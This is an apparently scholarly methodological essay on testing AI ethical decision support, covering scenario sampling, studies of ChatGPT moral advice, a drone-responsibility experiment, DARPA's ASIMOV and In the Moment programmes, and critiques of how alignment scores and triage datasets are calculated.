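With two scenarios, the typical error never falls below about 7 points, because that much comes from the choice of scenarios. Adding participants only makes the results for those two scenarios more precise. If the analysis ignores variation between scenarios, its estimate of uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, and it more often finds a general effect that does not exist. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* warns that the false alarm rate can approach 100%. Using 20 scenarios makes the estimate more accurate, but the false alarm rates in the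 last column stay the same unless the analysis changes too.

Even the right analysis can't make up for having only two scenarios. Two scenarios give a very poor estimate of how much the effect varies from one scenario to another, so the average effect would have to be about 12.7 times its standard error to be significant. With 20 scenarios, it would only have to be about 2.1 times its standard error.

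*Power contours* (2019) similarly notes that when everyone in an experiment sees every item, no number of participants can raise the chance of detecting an effect above a limit set by the items. It also suggests a way to divide resources between people and trials, by treating recruiting one person as equivalent to running a certain number of trials. If officers are hard to recruit, for example, it makes sense to give each one more trials. In a study of ethical decisions, the extra trials should use new scenarios where possible.

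The 16 versions of the sea rescue count as one scenario. They could show that operators treat tourists and migrants differently in this rescue, but to show the same about rescues in general, a researcher needs rescue scenarios without a drone, raft or heat signal.

### Advice from ChatGPT or a moral adviser

A model's advice normally depends on the facts, so the two change together. In the sea rescue, a model that multiplies the chance of survivors at the heat signal by their possible number would calculate an expected three survivors there when both figures are low, and recommend helping the crew of four. In every other version, it would recommend going to the heat signal. If operators help the crew only when both figures are low, they may be following the model or doing the same calculation themselves. To tell which, the researcher has to keep the facts the same and change or remove the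 advice.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied the advice given on a version of the trolley dilemma in which five people will die unless someone stops the trolley by pushing a stranger off a bridge to his death. Participants read the advice, then said whether pushing him was right. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". Each of the eight combinations was shown to different participants. ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022, and the researchers created the versions without an argument by deleting the sentences that gave reasons.

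The online experiment took place in May 2023, and the analysis includes 1,269 people. The percentages show how many thought it right to push the stranger:

| Supposed source | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

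The direction of the advice had a very large effect, but neither the source nor the argument made a detectable difference. With about 160 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a five-point difference between two conditions, but it was very unlikely to miss a 20-point difference.

Participants rated advice with an argument as more plausible, and they rated ChatGPT as a lesser moral authority than the human adviser, but neither opinion seems to have affected whether they followed the advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a dilemma, then find reasons for having followed it. The data also fit the simpler explanation that people in a five-minute online study agree with whatever they have just read. It would be useful to add a condition in which the advice came from a coin toss. If people followed the coin less, that would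 suggest they at least need to believe that the adviser has thought about the question.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere for two reasons. Krügel and colleagues chose this dilemma because advice had been surprisingly influential on it in earlier research, so it is not a typical scenario. They also excluded people who could not correctly identify their adviser and advice afterwards. Of those who remained, 681 had read advice to push and 588 advice not to. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to both, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so the exclusions may have affected the two groups differently. Some people may have rejected the advice and later misremembered it as agreeing with them. Excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was.

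The experiment also had no baseline condition, so its data can't show how many minds the advice changed. The advice to push probably changed more minds than the advice not to, because most people in other studies think pushing the stranger is wrong.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They used 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem and assigned 165 people to a control group or one of three others. In one group, participants joined a video call in which six actors gave the same answer to each dilemma. In the other two, participants heard an answer from a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI system, either alone or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. An assistant played the voice from recordings on cue. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice contradicted the usual answer.

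On a scale where a lower score means more conformity, the actors' group averaged 1.12, the voice with reasons 1.23 and the voice without reasons 1.56. The article defines this score as the distance from "predicted" responses derived from the control group, but the researchers had designed the advice to oppose the control group's answers, so taken literally, a low score would mean that people had resisted the advice. The predicted response was presumably the reverse of the control group's answer, since otherwise the main finding would be backwards.

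If the finding stands, the two studies may disagree because they gave different kinds of advice. People may need a reason to accept advice that seems odd to them, but not advice they already half believe. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in language, medium, dilemmas and measure. One experiment could settle it by giving expected and unexpected advice, each with and without reasons, on the same set of dilemmas. It should also vary the order of the dilemmas. Venerina and colleagues shuffled theirs once and kept that order for everyone in a condition, so they can't tell whether a late dilemma produced more conformity because of its content or because people were tired of disagreeing.

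### A drone that nobody could save

Neither study could count mistakes, because its dilemmas had no agreed right answer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a task with a right answer. Their simulated AI restricted actions for safety reasons, so it was not strictly an ethical decision-support model, but they wanted to know who would feel morally responsible when it failed.

The 274 participants, who were recruited online and presumably had little experience with drones, watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem such as a low battery, strong wind or an approaching tree. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, including flying higher, flying left and landing immediately. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one. One group could choose any of the six actions, while for the other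 groups the AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. The researchers made every action in the tenth flight lead to a crash so that every participant would experience at least one. They then asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

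Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not detectably differ from one another. The one-action group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

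On the tenth flight in the study by Faas and colleagues, all six actions failed, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Yet people who could choose between two useless options felt about as responsible as people who had six. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. It also shows how effective the "pseudo-choices" they warn designers against could be. Feeling responsible is therefore weak evidence that an operator could have prevented anything.

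The groups also reached the tenth flight with different histories. For people with one action, the AI's only suggestion had worked nine times in a row, so the crash must have looked like the AI's first mistake. Many of the others had already crashed drones through their own choices. Some of the difference in how responsible people felt could come from these histories rather than the number of buttons. Giving every group the same mixture of earlier successes and failures would separate the two effects. The ratings also concern only the last flight, so all 274 people rated a single scenario.

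*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) reports other results from the same experiment. The one-action group made the most accurate decisions, which was almost inevitable. But they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both gaps widened over the session. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between two, four and six actions, possibly because the AI kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study and removed ones that hardly anyone wanted. People who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, but success may have made them feel autonomous, since they learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone.

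### Counting good and bad advice separately

The drone experiment can't show whether people would reject bad advice, because for nine flights there was none, and on the tenth there was nothing better to choose. A study of that question needs trials in which the advice is wrong and another course of action is right. It also needs two scores, because total accuracy can hide large differences between operators. Suppose that three operators each complete 20 trials with two courses of action, and the advice is right in 15 of them:

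| Operator | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
| Checks the advice | 11 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |

The first two operators are equally accurate, although one of them contributes nothing. Their accuracy also depends on how often the researcher made the advice wrong. If the real model is wrong in one case out of 50, the operator who accepts everything will be right 98% of the time, and the operator who checks will be right about 73% of the time. The checker might still be the better choice if the model's rare mistakes kill many people, while wrongly rejecting good advice only causes a short delay. Readers can do this calculation for their own circumstances if they have both rates, but not if they only have a single accuracy figure.

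Accepting good advice doesn't prove that the advice helped, because the operator might have made the same decision without it. The researcher can ask for a first decision before showing the recommendation and count how often people switch, but people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Alternatively, the researcher can have a separate group decide without advice and use their decisions as a baseline.

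Each case should also appear with right advice in some trials and wrong advice in others. If the model is wrong only in the hardest cases, participants may fail to reject its advice just because those cases are hard. Half the participants could see a case with right advice and half with wrong advice, and the two groups could swap for the next case.

In an ethical scenario, the safest way to make advice bad is to base it on a factual error. In the sea rescue, the screen could show a 30% chance of finding 10 people while the model uses 20 in its calculation. The model would then calculate six expected survivors at the heat signal instead of three, and wrongly recommend leaving the crew. An operator might still have a moral reason to choose the heat signal, but anyone who checks the numbers can see that the recommendation is based on an error.

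### Varying the inputs without an operator

Developers can also vary a model's inputs with no operator present. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), a South Korean conference paper reprinted in the magazine *In Compliance*, does so for an artificial fighter pilot. The model separately scores compliance with national ethical principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China, and compliance with the law of armed conflict. The developers multiply each score by a term for the tactical situation, which covers situational awareness, time pressure, survivability and compatibility with allies, and then combine the results.

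The paper applies the model to 38 scenarios, with 100 sets of parameters and 1,000 battlefield states sampled at random. Running every combination would have produced 3.8 million scores from each part of the model. But the paper lists the scenarios only by title, such as "Limited airstrike in a civilian-populated area", without giving the number of civilians or the target. The random values don't supply those details, so the scores still apply only to the scenarios as their titles describe them.

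The developers then sorted the scenarios into groups, partly by how much the scores varied. A score is stable if it changes little when the model's inputs change slightly. A stable score can still be wrong, since a formula that gave every airstrike a score of 0.9 would be perfectly stable.

Stability can even result from averaging alone. Suppose the tactical term is a weighted average of its four factors, as the description suggests, and each factor varies independently with the developers' standard deviation of 0.1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the weights are equal and 0.10 if one factor has all the weight. A scenario with equal weights would therefore look twice as stable, although its mission is no clearer ethically.

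The developers place the airstrike in a populated area in their stable group, which they label "Suitable for autonomous AI decision-making" in their table, adding that human involvement can be minimised. It is fair to involve a human when scores are unstable, but that doesn't justify leaving the human out when they are stable. If the model consistently undervalued civilian lives, its scores would be stable, and this rule would remove the person most likely to object.

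The grouping table also has errors, at least in the reprint. The text says that all 38 scenarios fall into three groups, but the table lists only 34 (six, 17 and 11). It omits a friendly-fire incident (S29), a simultaneous attack and airspace conflict (S30), choosing targets in a coalition strike (S33) and recognising an enemy's gesture of surrender (S38). S29 and S30 are two of the three scenarios that the text identifies as having particularly high variation under the law of armed conflict. The table puts the third, escorting a civilian aircraft under threat (S31), in the stable group, which apparently clears it for autonomous decisions.

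Varying inputs this way is still a sensible early test, because it is worrying if a recommendation flips after a tiny change in an uncertain estimate.

### How ASIMOV makes scenarios harder

DARPA's ASIMOV programme also tests machines without an operator, in this case autonomous weapon systems. It is unusual in trying to vary ethical difficulty on a measured scale. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks contractors to build simulators that can produce many versions of a scenario and make them progressively harder. It suggests adding forces, reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. The second phase adds fighters close to civilians and perfidy, such as faking a surrender in order to attack.

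DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The programme manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The call sets targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score accurately, so 800 out of 1,000 would be 80%. Repeatability is the share of similar scenarios, with small variations such as a different type of sensor, that receive the same score, so 30 out of 50 would be 60%. The first-phase targets are 80% coverage and 68% repeatability, and both rise to 95% in the second phase. However, the call's summary table defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level, not just the same one. A benchmark that gave the same wrong level 50 times would score 100% under the first definition and 0% under the table's.

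Contractors have taken different approaches to difficulty. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers from the contractor Kitware, calculates it from the settings of each simulation. In its example of a drone detecting vehicles, a table converts rain, fog, altitude and the time from solar noon into ratings from 10 to 100, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the trial. The team chose this rule so that a system can't earn a high rating from a trial that was easy in some respect. But it also means that a flight at maximum altitude in the thickest fog and heaviest rain gets a difficulty of 10 if it takes place at noon.

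Another odd effect of the scoring is that a system can score higher when it fails a test, because its score is the lowest rating among the tests it passes. In one of Diller and colleagues' worked examples, a system passes three tests rated 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. On a second run it fails the test rated 30, and its score rises to 50. The share of tests passed, which they report separately as a confidence figure, falls from 100% to 66%, so anyone quoting the score should include that figure.

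Fog and altitude make it harder to see a vehicle, which is a different problem from deciding whether to attack it. According to the call, ASIMOV should measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. The REBAR framework can partly separate ethical reasoning from detection by giving the system perfect information instead of its camera's detections. It can also vary the number of bystanders, which is closer to what most people would call ethical difficulty.

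In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues score a scenario's difficulty before the simulation starts. In their example, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The simulator generates many permutations of such a scenario and scores the weapon's behaviour in each, while the difficulty score stays fixed. A fixed score is simpler, but it may cover very different decisions if the permutations move the convoy closer to the hospital or fill the taxi with passengers.

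Generating permutations of a scenario also leaves the number of scenarios unchanged. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a similar test for an autonomous weapon, with many situations sampled from two scenarios, one more ethically complex than the other. If the weapon behaves worse in the more complex scenario, the cause could be the complexity or some other difference between the two. Identifying the cause would require several scenarios at each level of complexity.

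A difficulty scale for ethics should also agree with human judgement to some extent. Researchers could give the same scenarios to military lawyers and officers and see whether they hesitate or disagree more over scenarios rated 90 than over those rated 30. The participants should get the facts in writing, because if they watched the simulation, they might hesitate only because of the fog.

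## Scoring decisions that have no agreed right answer

Two experienced rescue coordinators can read the same screen, get every fact right and still send the raft to different places. If a researcher marks one of them wrong, the mark shows only that the coordinator disagreed with whoever wrote the answer key. Most tests of AI models don't have this problem because nearly everyone agrees on the answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, concerns decisions where trusted people often disagree and no right answer exists, with combat triage as the main example.

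When a decision has no agreed right answer, the most obvious standard for scoring it is written guidelines, as in the Dutch triage experiment. Anyone can check the score against the text, and guidelines usually have some official authority. But they tend not to cover hard cases. People also differ in how readily they make exceptions to a rule, so scoring compliance favours those who make fewer.

A researcher can instead choose one person, such as a respected surgeon, and count how often the model decides as the surgeon would. This avoids having to match a panel whose members disagree, but the result depends on which surgeon the researcher chooses.

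Evaluators can also show experts a set of decisions and ask whether they would delegate future decisions to whoever made them. This method requires no answer key, and an army or a hospital would want to know the result before using a model. However, experts may trust a decision-maker for bad reasons.

In the Moment tests whether people are more willing to delegate to a model that makes decisions the way they do.

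### Who builds and who evaluates

DARPA planned two phases. The first, lasting 24 months, covers triage in small military units far from a hospital. The second, lasting 18 months, covers mass-casualty events, which overwhelm the available staff and supplies. The models are meant to match a group of trusted people in the first phase and one individual in the second. DARPA gives the example of a colonel who runs a field hospital and would be accountable for any decision a model made there.

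According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the models, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses work on policy and ethics. The call for proposals bars the evaluator from also holding a contract to measure how people decide or to build models.

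The second phase began in April 2025 and has added cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A cybersecurity model might have to choose between keeping a system running and keeping its data secret.

The call excludes models that need a human to make the difficult decisions during use. The person therefore mainly decides beforehand whether to delegate, and to whom. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, also expected it to support semi-automated systems in which a human could override the model.

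### Measuring how a person decides

The researchers first choose which decision-maker attributes to measure, based on a theory of decision-making. They then write scenarios in which people with more or less of an attribute should choose different actions. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe Soar Technology's work on two attributes. One is the tendency to save as many lives as possible, even if that means leaving the most severely wounded patient. The other is the tendency to favour patients likely to recover well enough to lead a normal life.

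Each trusted person answers alone, and nobody expects them to agree. DARPA anticipated a pool of perhaps three to five people for the evaluations and allowed no more than hundreds of questions in total. It also wanted the scenarios to involve the same thinking and stress as a real decision, for example by limiting people's time.

We can learn little from one answer, since a medic who usually saves the larger group may have a special reason not to in a particular case. Cohn and colleagues therefore score each answer on the attribute and represent the scores as a distribution using kernel density estimation, which places a small hump at each score and adds the humps together to make a smooth curve. The curve shows what the medic usually does and how much the medic's answers vary.

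An earlier method used a single number for each person, but alignment scores then bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for models designed to match perfectly. The curves spread the scores out, but smoothing can't replace missing answers. Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, whereas the first structured test had about 12 per attribute.

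### From two curves to one score

To calculate an alignment score, Cohn and colleagues compare the person's curve with the model's, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P is the person's distribution, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. KL measures how far one distribution is from another by adding up p × log₂(p/m) over all possible answers. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

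Suppose every question offers a choice between saving the larger group and treating the worst injury. The medic saves the larger group 80% of the time and the model 50% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.07. If the alignment score is 1 minus the divergence, the model scores 0.93. A model that reverses the medic's habit, saving the larger group only 20% of the time, still scores 0.72. An alignment score of this kind is therefore not a percentage of matching decisions, and a score of 0.72 may indicate poor alignment.

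Comparing overall distributions can also hide disagreement about individual cases. If the medic saves the larger group in the first five of ten scenarios and the model does so in the last five, their distributions are identical. The model gets a perfect score even though it disagrees with the medic in every scenario. DARPA wanted models to show a person's attributes in the same contexts as the person does, so researchers should also compare the decisions one by one.

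Cohn and colleagues later changed how they estimate a profile. They had a larger group of people answer simple trade-off questions as well as the realistic scenarios, and recorded how people with different attribute values tended to choose. If, for example, 70% of people who strongly favour saving the most lives choose an action, but only 20% of other people do, a new person's choice of that action is fairly good evidence that they share the preference. The score therefore depends less on an expert's opinion of what each answer means.

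### Tuning a model to the profile

The simplest way to tune a language model is to describe the attribute, such as risk aversion, in its instructions. In Kitware's newer method, the language model rates how strongly each course of action expresses the attribute, and a formula picks the one whose rating is closest to the target. If the target for risk aversion is 0.8 and two courses of action are rated 0.9 and 0.3, the formula picks the first. An operator can then see whether an odd decision came from a bad rating or from the target itself.

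The builders also supply a baseline model with no information about the attributes. DARPA suggested they could make one by switching off the attributes in a tuned model.

### Delegation targets and delegation results

The unlabelled decision-makers in DARPA's proposed delegation test are a tuned model, a baseline model and an experienced human. DARPA's first-phase target was for triage professionals to prefer the tuned model to the baseline 60% of the time. The second-phase target is 85% in the call's table of targets but 80% in its text.

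Kitware also gives 60% and 85% as targets for preference over baseline systems. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be far more ambitious, because a medic could prefer the tuned model every time and still not want either model to make decisions about a patient.

The evaluation team has since reported results in a set of undated slides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and report on 64. They measured four attributes:

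- Merit focus: giving priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: giving priority to patients with closer ties to one's own unit.
- Personal safety: putting one's own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: looking for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions from a model tuned to the available profile closest to their own, a model tuned to the least similar profile, and a baseline model.

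| What DARPA wanted to know | First-phase target | Second-phase target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people prefer the tuned model to the baseline | 60% | 85% (80% in the text) | 85% |
| How closely alignment scores track ratings of trust | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.22 for single attributes, 0.23 for several |
| Whether builders can tune a model to people | To the largest cluster of people | To one person | Significantly closer than the baseline on all four attributes |

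The 85% preference is well above the 50% that guessing would produce. With only 64 people, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, so it is too early to say whether the programme has met an 85% target. The comparison was also only between two models, so it doesn't show whether medics would have preferred either to a human colleague.

The trust results are weaker. A correlation of 0.22 or 0.23 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA's targets instead use the intraclass correlation, which is usually no higher than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so the models probably missed even the first-phase target.

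The two findings can both be true. Some people give high ratings to everyone and others to no one, which weakens the correlation across the group. When each person has to choose between two models, these habits no longer matter, and a small but consistent preference can produce a large majority. The 85% figure shows that medics usually preferred the tuned model, but they may not have trusted it much.

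Earlier studies by Cohn and colleagues were less successful. In a pilot with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but not for quality of life. When the researchers recalculated alignment from the same data using their new profile method, it predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they developed it after seeing the disappointing results, so it needs testing on new participants.

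Independent replication would also help. CACI leads the evaluation, but the slides name researchers from Kitware and BBN among the primary researchers. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes October 2025 trials that used the programme's equipment and methods. Medics assessed a simulated "lead medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The announcement gives no figures. Withholding that fact keeps prejudice for or against AI from affecting the answers, but medics who knew they were delegating to a machine might decide differently.

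### Sixty-two scenarios with labelled answers

Testing models on medics is slow and expensive, so the builders also need a test they can run without people. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset for this purpose. It contains 62 scenarios, each with some background, a question and several courses of action. Hu and colleagues chose six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts:

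| Attribute | Scenarios | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follow the rule, even if it wastes time | Make exceptions when the context suggests it |
| Fairness | 6 | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | Favour friends, one's own group or people of high status |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefer a predictable outcome, even if it is slightly worse on average | Accept a wider range of outcomes |
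| Continuing care | 12 | Stay with the current patient | Move on to new patients |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favour patients who have behaved better | Disregard how patients have behaved |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Do the most good for the group, even by withholding care from some | Put less weight on the total good |

Cognitive scientists wrote each scenario so that people with a high value of an attribute would choose differently from people with a low value. Each scenario's writer labelled the answers, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. Hu and colleagues intended the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions.

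An answer is correct if its label matches the target the researcher chose, so the same answer can be right for one target and wrong for another. *Alignment accuracy* is the share of correct answers for each attribute, averaged over the six attributes. Every attribute counts equally, so one protocol scenario affects the result seven times as much as one utilitarian scenario.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how a target can change a model's decision. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without a target, the model Mistral 7B treats the thief first because of his injuries, but when given a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

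Hu and colleagues define fairness as disregarding people's past actions, so by their definition the second decision also looks unfair. An officer who asked for high fairness and high moral desert would be giving the model contradictory instructions. The dataset mostly tests one attribute at a time, so such conflicts rarely come up.

ALIGN is software for comparing ways of tuning language models. Ravichandran and colleagues tested four general models, which received the target in their instructions, and two versions of Kaleido, a model that judges how relevant a value is to an action and whether it counts for or against it. The figures are alignment accuracies in per cent:

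| Model | Protocol focus | Fairness | Risk aversion | Continuing care | Moral desert | Utilitarianism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83 | 75 | 56 | 88 | 83 | 64 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 58 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 69 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 67 | 88 | 83 | 67 | 64 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 83 | 63 | 75 | 67 | 74 | 74 |
| Kaleido-L | 100 | 50 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 71 | 81 |
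| Kaleido-XXL | 100 | 50 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 83 | 83 |

Without a target, the four general models averaged between 49% and 50%. This is almost inevitable, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the target will usually match either the high target or the low one, but not both. The 50% therefore can't be used to infer the model's own values. Compared with this baseline, the two Kaleido models, which have the best averages, responded no better to fairness targets than a model that ignored them.

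Some of the differences in score reflect very few answers. Protocol focus has three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so the difference between 83% and 100% is one answer out of six.

In Hu and colleagues' original 2024 tests, the best model, Llama 2 13B, reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. They combined ten sampled answers to each question, whereas the ALIGN experiments used one, so the lower recent scores don't show that models have become worse at this. *DecisionFlow* (2025) also uses the dataset's six attributes, as 12 targets.

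All these scores measure how well a model follows instructions about an attribute. The labels come from the people who wrote the scenarios, so the scores don't show that the model decides like any actual medic.

### Equal scores with different failures

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B both average 75%, but Mistral is much worse at following instructions about risk, and Qwen is worse at following those about moral desert. An invented example shows why this matters. A trusted medic and two models make the same ten decisions, five about fairness and five about risk:

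| Choice | Attribute | Medic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly hurt civilian or less hurt soldier | Fairness | Civilian | Civilian | **Soldier** |
| Badly hurt prisoner or less hurt guard | Fairness | Prisoner | Prisoner | **Guard** |
| Badly hurt private or less hurt general | Fairness | Private | Private | **General** |
| Badly hurt stranger or less hurt friend | Fairness | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger |
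| Badly hurt rival or less hurt colleague | Fairness | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Proven drug or a stronger one that may fail | Risk aversion | Proven drug | **Stronger drug** | Proven drug |
| Slow road or a fast one that may be mined | Risk aversion | Slow road | **Fast road** | Slow road |
| Treat here or fly out through a storm | Risk aversion | Treat here | **Fly out** | Treat here |
| Usual dose or an untested higher one | Risk aversion | Usual dose | Usual dose | Usual dose |
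| Simple bandage or a delicate operation | Risk aversion | Bandage | Bandage | Bandage |

Both models match the medic seven times out of ten. The dataset's formula, which averages the two attributes, also gives each model 70%. But Model A takes risks that the medic would avoid, while Model B leaves badly hurt people waiting because of who they are. A hospital might use Model A if a doctor had to approve every risky treatment, but letting Model B decide who goes first would be much harder to justify.

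Publishing a score for each attribute would show the difference, but five decisions per attribute are too few to rule out chance. If a model's three mismatches fell at random among the ten decisions, all three would concern the same attribute about one time in six. Researchers should therefore test each attribute with many more decisions and check whether the mismatches lean the same way. All three of Model B's favour soldiers or people in authority, which is more worrying than three unrelated mismatches.

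### When the trusted person is wrong

A model that matches a person will also copy that person's faults. If a medic always treats his own unit first, a model can get a perfect alignment score by doing the same. The model may do more harm than the medic, because DARPA imagines using a model of a few trusted people across the entire force.

Affiliation focus is one of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, so a model could copy this preference. Dstl's version of the question assumes that the patients have comparable injuries, and favouring one's own side may then be a permissible tie-breaker. When injuries are unequal, choosing by side would conflict with the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Some preferences therefore should not be built into any military model, even if they are a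 real and stable part of how someone decides.

Delegation does not solve this problem if the people judging the model share its faults. In McVay and colleagues' study, each medic judged a model chosen for its similarity to that medic. A medic who favoured his own unit would probably have liked a model that did the same.

Agreement alone seems to increase trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed triage decisions to 263 people with no medical training. When a simulated decision-maker had made the same choice as a participant in a similar case, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Participants could easily see whether a decision resembled their own but had little basis for judging whether it was good.

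The programme can reasonably reply that the delegation test measures what it is supposed to measure, because *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. DARPA also argues that where no right answer exists, trust needs some basis other than accuracy. Its reference decision-makers already make critical decisions of this kind, so a model that copies one of them should at least be no worse than someone the military already relies on.

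DARPA also wants attributes that people can understand, so that a commander can choose a suitable profile for the situation. This is an advantage over a model with fixed values that nobody can inspect, because the commander can reject a profile that strongly favours the medic's own unit. The programme also employs specialists in law and ethics to advise the researchers.

However, this reply gives no way to tell a legitimate difference in style from a fault. Two good medics may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, but it doesn't follow that they may differ in how much they favour their friends. An alignment score treats both attributes the same way. The people in the reference pool may also have earned their reputation by performing difficult operations well, which is little evidence of whether they allocate scarce care justly.

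The first-phase goal is to tune the model to the largest cluster of trusted people. This has the same weakness as any majority standard. If three of five medics favour their own unit and two don't, the model will copy the three.

A person with good values may also be a poor choice for a particular decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate a decision to an agent depends on the agent's accuracy and available actions, as well as its values. A model could share a medic's priorities but misread a patient's blood pressure. In the Moment gives the models information in a form they can process, so that errors of perception don't interfere with the study of decisions. Its main results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if it had to examine the patients itself.

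Changes to the delegation test could address some of these objections. The researchers could include scenarios with one clearly unlawful option and tune some models to profiles that favour it. If medics still preferred the model most like them, their willingness to delegate would be poor evidence of ethical quality. The researchers could also ask medics with different profiles, lawyers and former patients to judge the same decisions. These judges would still disagree about many of the decisions, but the researchers could easily identify a model trusted only by people whose profiles resembled its own.

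## Checking that scenarios and participants stand in for real work

We learn little about a real casualty station from a medic's choice between two simulated decision-makers unless the invented patients require the same judgement as real ones. Researchers can test this with five checks that take fairly few resources. The order matters because a later check is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed. For example, if participants misread the facts, their reasons concern a different case from the one the researcher wrote.

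### Five checks, from expert review to interviews

Expert review comes first because it can catch mistakes before any participant sees them. For the sea-rescue case, a coastguard officer could say whether a drone would carry only one raft, and a maritime lawyer could say whether either choice would be unlawful. The reviewers should do the task before they read what it is meant to test, since people who know which principles are supposed to conflict will tend to see that conflict. Experts are poor judges of what beginners will misunderstand, because they fill gaps in the text from experience. They may also overlook bias that matches their profession's habits. If coastguard officers always rescue the people they can see, they may not notice that the scenario makes the other choice look foolish.

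The next step is a comprehension pilot, in which people similar to the intended participants read the draft and retell it in their own words. A quiz is quicker but covers only the misunderstandings the researcher anticipated. For example, someone who believes the drone can come back with a second raft faces no dilemma, and might never mention that belief unless asked to describe what happens next. The pilot needs enough people to reveal less common misunderstandings. One that affects one reader in ten has an 88% chance of turning up at least once among 20 people, but only a 41% chance among five. Even a perfect retelling doesn't show that the reader found the story morally difficult.

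To find out whether participants noticed the conflict in a scenario, the researcher can ask them, after they have decided, what counts against each option. Asking beforehand would point them to the conflict. If someone sends the raft to the heat signal and never mentions the crew left in the water, the researcher can ask a follow-up question to establish whether they overlooked the crew or thought the choice obvious.

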